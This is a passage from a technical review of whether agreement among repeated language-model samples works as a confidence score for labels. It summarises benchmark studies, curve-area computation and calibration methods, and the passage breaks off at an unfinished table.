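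The runners also did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with a fixed prompt and known versions, on 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had a higher mean vote share than GPT-4.1 mini (0.89 against 0.82), but both answered 48% of questions correctly. Its correlation was again lower (0.35 against 0.41), though a difference that small could easily be chance. The audit is good evidence that a model can be more repeatable without being more accurate, but weaker evidence that a more repeatable model's score ranks answers less well.

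### Wrong answer keys and a better result from Claude

Some of the repeated errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. Ding found GPQA questions that appear ambiguous or have a doubtful answer key, including one that the models consistently answered against the key. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every runner who sampled the question got a wrong answer with high agreement. Sampling noise is unlikely to cause errors that recur across people and prompts, but a wrong key would produce the same pattern.

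Mistakes in the answer key would have to be very common for agreement to be a reliable confidence score. For GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers to be 80% accurate, about 22 of the 37 errors per 100 entries would have to be mistakes in the key. Ding describes such mistakes in only a minority of questions.

Results from another provider also count against this explanation. As an exploratory check, Ding put 48 of the questions to three Claude models from Anthropic, ten times each:

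| Model | Correlation with majority correctness | Wrong at a vote share of 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 36% |

Sonnet 4.6 did much better than any version of GPT-4.1. With an accuracy of 63%, a perfect ordering without ties would give a correlation of about 0.84, so its 0.74 is close to the maximum. If Sonnet's high-agreement answers match the answer key 80% of the time, errors in the key are unlikely to explain why GPT-4.1's match it only 52% of the time.

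The Sonnet result also limits the critics' case by showing that agreement can be a good guide on hard questions with few options. Opus 4.7 fits their case better. It had a vote share of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, but its accuracy was 58%, below Sonnet's. With only 48 questions, the ranking of the two models is uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation is 0.54 to 0.90 for Sonnet and 0.19 to 0.67 for Opus.

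### When voting lowers accuracy

If a model's most frequent answer is wrong, a majority vote discards the occasional correct sample. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. A 64-sample majority vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna had predicted a rate of at least a third and confirmed the prediction on 151 questions set aside for the test.

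These rates are less alarming than they seem because they largely reflect how often the models were wrong. Voting lowers accuracy on nearly every question where the correct answer appears in some samples but is not the most common, and the majority answer was wrong on 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gain per question where voting helped was larger than the loss per question where it hurt.

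Accuracy by confidence bin is a more direct test of the score:

| Vote share | Qwen: support | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: support | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to below 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to below 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Qwen's high bin is clearly more accurate than its other two, although nearly half of the answers in it are wrong. Its medium bin is less accurate than its low bin, so accuracy does not rise steadily from low to high. Llama's high bin is the least accurate of its three, but it holds only 35 questions, and two more correct answers would have made it the most accurate.

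Llama is also a poor test of any confidence score, because guessing would be right 25% of the time and a single Llama sample is right 27.3% of the time. Lucky guesses look like unlucky ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates how much this limits discrimination. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the accuracy of guessing, and suppose that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. The share of questions it knows, K, and the highest possible AUROC are then

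K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

highest AUROC = ½ × (1 + K ÷ a)

With the majority accuracies above, the limit is 0.63 for Llama and 0.71 for Qwen, so even an ideal score could do little better than chance on Llama's answers. Qwen is the more useful case, and Bahuguna treats it as the main one.

Another objection is that GPQA's wrong options are designed to be plausible, which can lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer. Nobody designs the wrong labels in a task such as sorting customer messages, so equally plausible wrong answers may be rarer there. This is a good reason not to apply GPQA's error rates to ordinary classification, although repeated errors also occur without designed distractors.

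### Repeated errors in larger models

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied trivia and science questions that models answer in their own words. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning. They applied this strict definition to nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

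Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models grow, they therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes have a vote share of 1.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing methods can detect these errors. One method, semantic entropy, measures how much the samples differ in meaning, so it uses much the same information as the vote share. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when all the wrong answers in the test set varied between samples, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were all self-consistent.

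The low figures are largely due to the test's design. If the samples agree completely on every wrong answer, a correct answer can at best tie with a wrong one, so a score based on agreement can hardly exceed 0.5. The result confirms that agreement cannot detect self-consistent errors, but it does not show how well the score works on an ordinary mix of errors.

Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. Although these classifiers do not depend on agreement, their AUROC also fell, from 0.86–0.96 on errors that varied across samples to 0.69–0.86 on self-consistent errors. This suggests that self-consistent errors resemble correct answers in the model's internal activity as well as in its output. However, these errors tend to be specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made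 a self-consistent error.

### A more repeatable judge that agreed less with people

The critics' point also applies when a model gives a score instead of a label. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two locally run models rate 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people rated the same responses and agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.

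| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |

Llama's ratings were more repeatable than the other judge's but further from the human scores. Llama rated responses 23 points too high on average, and repeating the rating reproduced that bias. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, but the difference in distance from the human scores is too large to be.

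The study compared only two judge models, and all the responses they scored came from GPT-2, a small, old model. It also compares one judge with another, whereas the self-consistency score compares items labelled by the same model. Llama could be the worse judge overall and still be more accurate on the responses it scored consistently than on the rest. Tiwari's result is a reason not to choose a model for its repeatability, but it provides little evidence about whether to trust a model's unanimous labels more than its split ones.

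### Newer models and reasoning models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models make fewer errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. Instead of repeating a prompt, they changed it in up to ten ways, such as rewording the question or reordering the options, with three variants of each kind. They then scored how far the answers agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their counts give these error rates:

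| Consistency | Observations | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

In this table, an inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one, so the score does carry information about accuracy. A reviewer who read only the inconsistent tenth of the answers would find 40% of the errors. The other 60% would pass as reliable, and in more than three quarters of those, all the variants led to the same wrong answer. Raising the cut-off to complete consistency lowers the share of observations that are consistent but wrong only slightly, from 5.24% to 5.05%.

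The 60% is close to the two thirds estimated for GPT-4's unanimous errors in annotation, although the models and tasks differ. Repeating an identical prompt changes a model's answers less than rewording it does, so plain repetition would probably leave even more of the errors in the high bin. However, the observations are not independent, because each question appears many times.

A similar pattern appears when open models answer medical questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They define confidence as how stable an answer is under repeated sampling and state that it is not the probability that the answer is correct. When the models had no reference material, confidence averaged 94.9 out of 100 for correct answers and 86.8 for wrong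 ones.

A radiologist marked which wrong options could plausibly harm a patient. The models chose such an option in 12.0% of cases, and in 8.0% of cases they did so with a confidence of at least 80. So about two thirds of the potentially harmful errors would have passed a cut-off at 80.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The main study by Ding did not include any. Bahuguna tried to test three through hosted services, but one was unavailable and the other two often used up their output allowance before answering. Althoubi avoided these problems by running open models, including two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning because the model is otherwise identical.

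Althoubi drew eight samples for each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks and calculated the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem match. If a problem has n wrong samples, and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

chance of a match = Σ over wrong answers of nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1))

If four wrong samples split 3–1, the share of pairs that match is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) ÷ (4 × 3), or 0.5. Switching reasoning on raised the average share in all ten comparisons. On GPQA, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Wrong answers agree more when a model reasons, which makes them harder to detect by voting.

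Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement still ranked answers well:

| Model | Problems | AUROC, reasoning on | AUROC, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | Four other benchmarks | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | Four other benchmarks | 0.83 | 0.89 |

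These values are much better than most of GPT-4.1's, but they may overstate how well the score would work for classification. MATH-500 consists of mathematics problems with open answers, so wrong answers can differ from one another. Pooling easy and hard benchmarks may have raised the other figures. On GPQA alone, Gemma-3-12B, a model without reasoning training, reached only 0.61, where lucky guesses limit the highest possible value to 0.74.

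Althoubi suggests that agreement failed in Bahuguna's experiment because errors were concentrated. Reasoning training cannot have caused this concentration, because neither of Bahuguna's models had any. Bahuguna leaves the cause open.

Other work on reasoning models is more favourable to the score. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares self-consistency with accuracy in 36 combinations of models and datasets and finds that the two rise together, but it does not treat the score as a probability of being correct either.

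For a very accurate model, saturation can be almost harmless. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, put 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test to GPT-5 five times each. All five answers agreed on 92.8% of the questions, and the majority answer was right on 99.0%. Taking the majority answer corrected 18 wrong first answers and changed no correct ones.

About ten answers were still wrong after the vote. Ku reports that in such cases the leading models typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. The samples had disagreed mainly on errors that voting corrected, so the score could flag few of the errors that remained. A reviewer who checked the roughly 75 questions with split votes would find little to correct.

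Even if all ten remaining errors were unanimous, about 99% of GPT-5's unanimous answers would be right. But GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA were right 52% of the time. The vote shares are nearly the same in both cases, so a user without gold labels could not tell from them which accuracy to expect.

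## Agreement as a way to sort work, compared with other confidence signals

A team that can check only some of its labels wants to check the wrong ones first. Only the order of the scores matters for this, so a score can be useful even if all its values are far too high. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that giving every prediction the same score, equal to the overall accuracy, brings expected calibration error (ECE) to zero but does nothing to separate errors from correct predictions.

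*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) sorts work by agreement among three language models, which judge whether company reports comply with accounting standards. The sorting rule is the same as with repeated samples from one model, but the votes come from three models. Human annotators review the 8,839 items on which the models disagree, or 44% of the total. The 11,161 unanimous items skip human review, so the procedure does not show how many of them are wrong.

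### Accuracy-rejection curves

*Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) compares classifiers that may decline to label an item. An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate the remaining labels are as the classifier rejects more of the items with the lowest scores. Coverage is the fraction of items that remain. In the shop, a rejected message goes to a member of staff.

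Suppose that the shop has labelled 100 messages and sorted them into three bins:

| Bin | Texts | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Medium | 25 | 17 | 68% |
| Low | 15 | 9 | 60% |

The curve then has three points:

| Rejected bins | Share rejected | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Low | 15% | 85% | 83.5% |
| Low and medium | 40% | 60% | 90% |

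The area under the curve (AUARC) summarises it in one number, where higher is better. A random score would leave accuracy at about 80% however many texts the shop rejected, for an area of about 0.80. For the three bins, the area depends on how one joins the points. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next cut-off:

0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.835 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.869

Linear interpolation draws straight lines between the points. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every item has been rejected, so the last line climbs from 90% to 100%. Using the average height of each line gives

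0.15 × 0.818 + 0.25 × 0.868 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.910

Most of the difference comes from the last line, which wrongly implies that the shop could keep raising accuracy by rejecting more of the high bin. All 60 texts in that bin have the same score, so the shop could only choose among them at random, and accuracy would stay at about 90%.

Stepwise interpolation is slightly too strict in the other bins. If staff had time to read 25 messages, they could read the 15 in the low bin and ten chosen at random from the medium bin. The remaining labels would be about 85.6% accurate, compared with 83.5% on the stepwise curve. Breaking ties at random throughout gives an area of 0.878, much closer to the stepwise result than to the linear one.

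### Four samples against cheaper signals

Merdjanovska and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether repeated samples sort labels better than cheaper signals do. They used four datasets: film reviews with two sentiment labels (872 texts), film reviews with five (2,210), question titles with ten topics (6,000), and pairs of search queries and products with four degrees of relevance (8,604). For the vote share, they drew four samples per item at a temperature of 1.0. They compared it with these signals:

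- **Stated confidence:** the model writes a number from 0 to 100 with its label. In one variant, it gives its two best guesses with a confidence for each, and the first guess counts. Another variant averages the stated confidence over four samples.
- **Label-token probability:** the probability that the network assigned to the label it produced. This requires no extra text or calls, but the service has to reveal the probabilities.
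- **Verbalization logprobs:** a new method that combines the other two. It replaces each digit of the stated confidence with an average over all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities.

The formula for verbalization logprobs is

confidence = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d)

where each sum runs over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose that the model writes "95", but gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and was certain of the 5. The result is 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + 5, or 92. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation.

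These are the averages over the four datasets for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share, four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 4.0× |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.758 | 0.713 | 1.7× |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 2.3× |
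| Stated confidence, mean of four | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.741 | 0.734 | 6.8× |
| Label-token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 1.0× |
| Verbalization logprobs | 0.670 | 0.234 | not given | 0.736 | 1.7× |
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | not given | 0.652 | 1.0× |

The vote share is worse at ranking errors than any other real signal, although only one of them takes more compute. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is also the highest, but random numbers have a lower ECE than most of the real signals, so ECE is a poor guide to usefulness here.

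The result was probably weak because most items received the maximum vote share. Random rejection leaves accuracy unchanged, so the area for random numbers is the model's accuracy, about 65%. If the vote share was higher than accuracy in every confidence bin, an ECE of 0.296 means it averaged about 0.95. A split vote among four samples scores at most 0.75, so at least about four fifths of the items must have been unanimous. The stepwise area then implies that unanimous labels were right about 69% of the time.

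This is closer to the favourable evidence than it seems. GPT-4's unanimous labels on the 27 annotation tasks were 19 points more accurate than its split-vote labels, yet by the earlier estimate, sorting the labels into these two groups gives an AUROC of only about 0.60.

### Why the vote share fell from first place to last

Merdjanovska and colleagues report the area under the curve with both linear and stepwise interpolation for five signals. Of these, the vote share has the largest area with linear interpolation and the smallest with stepwise interpolation. The vote share takes only a few values, so linear interpolation draws long lines between the points on its curve, and the longest line reaches an accuracy that no cut-off can achieve. The label-token probability scores 0.723 with either method because it takes many values, so the points on its curve are close together.

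The vote share ranked first under linear interpolation because it was nearly constant. Giving every item the same score would have done even better. The curve would be a straight line from 65% accuracy to 100%, with an area of about 0.83, more than any real signal achieved.

Breaking ties at random would still leave the vote share below stated confidence. With four fifths of the items in the top group, it would add less than 0.01 to the vote share's stepwise area of 0.683.

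Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the public code of several earlier studies. Researchers commonly calculated areas with a general-purpose function that joins points with straight lines. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) had already described a similar flaw in image classification, where one program let the error rate drop to zero after the last available cut-off. That paper's own version keeps the error rate constant there. Even a correctly computed area partly reflects the classifier's overall accuracy, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes for a closely related measure. Comparing signals for one model is therefore safer than comparing areas between models.

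Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave much the same result. The vote share fell from first of four signals to last, and its area dropped from 0.814 to 0.703. Its AUROC was 0.579, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence and 0.710 for the two-guess variant. The service that ran the model did not provide the label-token probability.

Stated confidence also has few distinct values. On the two-label film reviews, Qwen3-32B used eight numbers and gave a confidence of exactly 95 more than half the time. A user who rejected 23.6% of the reviews would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but to exceed 98% they would have to move to the next cut-off and reject 39.7%. Verbalization logprobs had finer steps and reached 98% by rejecting 28.1%.

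### Whether four samples are too few

Four samples give a coarse score. If a model chooses one label for a text 90% of the time, all four samples will agree about two times in three, and the text will then get the same score as one on which the model never changes its label. Merdjanovska and colleagues chose four because earlier work had found little gain from more, but they accept that the best number may vary between models and tasks.

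In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) drew ten samples at a temperature of 0.5. Their five datasets had between 3 and 151 labels each and included claims to check against evidence and requests from bank customers. They also tested P(True), which scores an answer by the probability the model gives to "true" when shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true or false.

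Their version of label probability covers the whole label set. A label such as "very positive" has two tokens and shares the first with "very negative", so they multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a label. They do this for every permitted label and divide each result by the total. These are averages over nine open models:

| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confidence in every label | 0.500 | 0.276 |
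| Vote share, ten samples | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Stated confidence as a percentage | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence on a five-point verbal scale | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| P(True) | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Label probability over the whole set | 0.764 | 0.223 |

Taking more samples did not make the vote share a better confidence score here, but the low temperature makes this a weak test. Accuracy was 72%, so an ECE of 0.254 implies an average vote share of about 0.98, which means the ten samples must nearly always have been identical. Cook and Song acknowledge that other settings might work better.

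A stronger reason to doubt that extra samples are worth buying is that they estimate a probability the model already computes in a single call. The models in this test gave a label without reasoning first, so at a temperature of 1, a label's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. More samples could therefore bring the vote share's score closer to the 0.764 that label probability achieves, but probably not much higher. Four samples do lose information, but when the service reveals token probabilities, reading the label's probability from one call is a cheaper way to recover it.

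### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before choosing a label, different chains of reasoning can end in different labels, each chosen with near certainty at the last step. Bahuguna measured this with Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA and found that even among samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the median odds for the chosen letter over the next best were at least 780 million to one. Detecting the disagreement therefore requires sampling several chains.

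Merdjanovska and colleagues' results with reasoning switched on fit this account. For Qwen3-32B, the AUROC of the label-token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, while the vote share's rose from 0.573 to 0.622. Stated confidence still did better, with an AUROC of 0.659 at 1.2 times the basic cost, compared with 4.1 times for the vote share. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning did not improve the vote share's AUROC, which was 0.569.

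The vote share did much better in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, with 100 samples per question. Averaged over 36 combinations of reasoning models and datasets, its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.732 for a score trained on correctness labels, 0.655 for the average token probability of the response, and 0.635 for stated confidence. However, few users would pay for 100 samples per item. The tasks were also mathematics problems and questions with open answers, where wrong answers can vary widely between samples. The vote share can therefore be the best signal available, but this result doesn't show that it will be when the model chooses from a short list of labels.

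Other comparisons disagree too. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that variously favoured stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement. It finds that whether stated confidence or token probabilities look better can depend on the way of measuring, even for the same answers. For example, signals can be compared at a very low false-alarm rate, which some uses require. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested safety and hallucination detectors with false alarms held to 1%. At that limit, stated confidence caught only 15.5% of the problem cases with reasoning on and 10% with it off, and scores based on token probabilities worked better.

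Ding compared three signals on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate of accepted answers against coverage. A lower AURC is better.

| Signal | Correlation with majority correctness (95% interval) | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence, mean of ten | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.30 | 0.32 |
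| P(True) | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three rankings | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.55) | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The vote share has the highest correlation but the worst AURC. The intervals overlap almost completely, so 50 questions are too few to show which signal is best, and the vote share could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the other signals on hard questions. The figures for stated confidence are not comparable with the others because they cover only the 39 questions for which Ding could extract a number.

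If someone already has several samples, counting the labels appears to be enough to score confidence. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models grade students' answers five times each and compared 14 ways of scoring disagreement. Entropy over the grades had the best average rank for AUROC (4.71), followed by the vote share (4.82). The best method based on the similarity of the models' written explanations had an average rank of 6.97. Average ranks do not show how large the differences were, and the study did not include stated confidence or token probabilities.

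### Deciding where to draw more samples

Agreement can also determine how many samples an item gets. A rule can stop sampling early when the samples agree and continue when they don't. Ding simulated such a rule on the samples already collected and found that the rule needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, a 60% reduction, with the same majority error. The reduction was 82% when GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step.

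Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, describe the calculation behind a widely used version. Let v₁ and v₂ be the numbers of votes for the top two answers, and let p be the chance that the leader wins when the next vote goes to one of the two. The rule treats p as uncertain, with a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and stops when the probability that p exceeds one half passes a threshold. After n identical answers and no others, that probability is

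1 − (½)^(n + 1)

Four identical answers give 0.969, enough for a threshold of 0.95. If one vote goes to another answer, the leader needs six.

Kim and colleagues compared this rule with always drawing 16 samples, using three small models. The rule used 49% to 63% less computation on GSM8K, but only 7% to 27% less on Omni-MATH, a harder set of math problems where the samples agreed less. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points on either. Their own method accepts a single response when its token probabilities are high enough, and gives more confident responses extra weight in later votes. It used 64% to 71% less computation on GSM8K.

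These rules work even where agreement is a poor indicator of correctness, because they only have to predict which answer would be most common with more samples.

Bahuguna's agreement gate makes the same trade-off. It draws eight samples and accepts the most common answer if its share is at least 0.75. Otherwise, it takes a vote over 64 samples.

| Method | Qwen: mean samples | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: mean samples | Llama: accuracy |
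|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 32 | 36.2% | 32 | 30.3% |
| Agreement gate | 40.4 | 36.8% | 45.6 | 31.2% |
| Always 64 | 64 | 36.9% | 64 | 31.3% |

The gate is nearly as accurate as the full 64-sample vote while using 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama. None of the 22 settings that Bahuguna tried was meaningfully more accurate than always using 64 samples. Bahuguna did not test a fixed number of samples equal to the gate's average, so the results do not show that the gate is more accurate than a fixed number of that size.

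Confidence signals can also be used to weight votes, which is a different task from sorting work. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted each sampled answer by the model's confidence in it. With P(True) as the weight, voting over ten samples was as accurate, on average, as unweighted voting over 18.6. A yes-or-no statement of confidence was the best calibrated signal after adjustment, but it saved the fewest samples.

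Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one would be perfectly calibrated. It would be excellent for choosing which questions a person should review, but useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Bahuguna found this pattern in the odds for the final letter. Across all questions, 82% of correct samples had high odds, compared with 76% of wrong ones, but there was no detectable difference between correct and wrong samples for the same question.

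### Sending uncertain items to another model

A routing cascade uses a cheap model first and passes its low-agreement items to a more expensive one. Ding simulated this with the GPT-4.1 models:

| Policy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-4.1 nano | 30% |
| Always GPT-4.1 | 33% |
| Always GPT-4.1 mini | 40% |
| Random routing | 30–34% |
| Routing by vote share | 30–36% |
| Perfect routing, using the answer key | 44% |

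Routing by vote share was slightly better than routing at random, so agreement contained some information about which items to pass on. But always using the mid-tier model was better than both. The cascade sent difficult questions to GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate than mini on this material.

The value of sorting by agreement depends on what happens to the uncertain items. A human reviewer who labels them reliably can reduce errors even if agreement ranks items only modestly well, while a second model with the same weaknesses as the first may add cost without reducing errors. Before sending uncertain items to a second model, a user should measure its accuracy on those items.

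### Turning vote shares into accuracies

Histogram binning replaces each vote share with the accuracy measured on labelled items in the same bin, as in the ten-text example. The shop can then apply those accuracies to new texts. Using the bins from the 100 messages, if 600 of the next 1,000 fell in the high bin, the shop could expect about 60 errors among them. These accuracies should apply only to similar texts labelled with the same model, prompt and sampling settings.

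Measured accuracy doesn't always rise with the vote share. Isotonic regression corrects this by merging neighbouring bins whose accuracies are in the wrong order. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 19 of 56 questions in its low bin and 23 of 83 in its medium bin, so isotonic regression would give both bins 42 ÷ 139, or 30%, and leave the high bin at 53%.

Users can also set the cut-off for automatic acceptance from labelled items. Kim and colleagues look for the lowest confidence score at which the accepted answers reach a target accuracy. The vote share may have no such cut-off. If unanimous labels are right 69% of the time, no cut-off will reach 90% accuracy, and the user needs a better signal or a better model.

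Another option is to use the labelled items to combine the vote share with other signals. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fitted a model to seven measures that take little compute, including the vote share of four samples and the length of the responses. Of 100 answers, 62 were correct, including 47 of the 50 with the highest combined scores. The ranking was less useful in the lower half, where six of the next 25 answers and nine of the last 25 were correct. The test is small and does not show how much the vote share contributed.

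*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* proposes a way to calibrate confidence without correctness labels. For each question in a calibration set, the user draws two responses and records only whether their answers match. A single match is weak evidence about one question, but the match rate over many questions with similar initial scores estimates how repeatable their answers are. If the second answer matches the first on 170 of 200 questions with a token probability near 0.9, new answers with that probability get a confidence of 0.85. Isotonic regression smooths these rates. After calibration, each new question needs only one response.

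The paper proves that, as the calibration set grows, the score becomes calibrated to self-consistency, which here means the probability that another response would give the same answer. It does not prove that the score becomes calibrated to correctness. If only 140 of the 200 answers were right, the method would still assign a score of 0.85 where the accuracy was 0.70, and the difference could not be detected from the matches.

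In the tests, the gap was often small. Recalibrating token probabilities in this way reduced their ECE, measured against correctness, from 0.197 to 0.069, but barely changed their AUROC, which went from 0.655 to 0.647. A version that learned a new score from the model's internal activity, using five responses per training question, reached an AUROC of 0.708.

The method would work much less well for a model that repeats its mistakes. GPT-4.1's mean vote share on GPQA was 0.89, so two of its responses would match at least about 80% of the time. The method would therefore give its answers an average confidence of at least about 0.8, but only 48% of its majority answers were correct.

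## How sample count, temperature and cut-offs decide which bin an item falls in

Some of the weak results for the self-consistency score may come from measuring it badly. A vote share from four or five samples is only a rough estimate of the probability that the model gives a text its preferred label. Temperature changes that probability, and the user's cut-offs decide which bin the estimate falls in. Sampling error, a different temperature or a different cut-off can each move a text from the high bin to the low one, even though its label is no less likely to be correct.

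### One vote, several possible bins

Published cut-offs vary widely. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts results from clinical trial reports. A language model extracts each value several times. Confidence is high if every run gives the same value, medium if at least half the runs match, and low if most of them differ. The level also depends on the source text. For example, a unanimous value is rated only medium if a table header leaves some doubt about which patients the value covers. People check all the medium and low values, which typically make up no more than 10% of the total.

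*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* uses a single cut-off, keeping a label only if it appears in at least four of five runs, on the grounds that three of five is too lenient. It marks texts without such a label as ambiguous. Bahuguna used bins 0.25 wide, and Ding counted a vote share of 0.8 or more as high agreement.

Quantile cut-offs put equal numbers of items in each bin. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) sorts 302 forecasting questions into thirds by how widely the model's probability is spread over possible answers. Accuracy was 56% in the most concentrated third, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the most spread out. The spread is computed from token probabilities, so it takes enough different values to allow equal thirds. Equal thirds are impossible when most vote shares are tied at 1, because no cut-off can separate a top third from the other tied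 items.

A text with four votes out of five would fall into these bins:

| Rule | Bin for a 4–1 vote |
|---|---|
| All runs match, at least half match, or fewer (Ren and colleagues) | Medium |
| At least four of five runs (*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*) | Accepted |
| Bins 0.25 wide (Bahuguna) | Highest |
| Vote share of at least 0.8 (Ding) | High |
| Entropy score of at least 0.8 (Wind and colleagues) | Below the cut-off |
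| Thirds (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*) | Depends on the other items |

The number of labels also affects which bins can be filled. With two labels, the vote share cannot fall below 0.5, so a bin for lower shares would stay empty even if the model guessed at random, and an empty bin is therefore no evidence that the model was confident. Bahuguna's lowest bin, from 0.25 to just below 0.5, suits questions with four options but would be empty in a two-label task. The low level in the clinical-trial system would also be empty in such a task if it depended on agreement alone, because at least half the runs would always match.

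### What 0.8 means on an entropy scale

Wind and colleagues, who tested 34 models on radiology questions, also put their cut-off at 0.8, but they did not apply it to the vote share. Their score uses the entropy of the votes:

confidence = 1 − H ÷ log(number of options + 1), where H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of votes for each answer, and the extra option covers responses that contain no readable answer. H is zero when all the votes agree, so a unanimous answer scores 1. With 20 samples, the two scores compare as follows:

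| Votes | Vote share | Entropy score, four options | Entropy score, five options |
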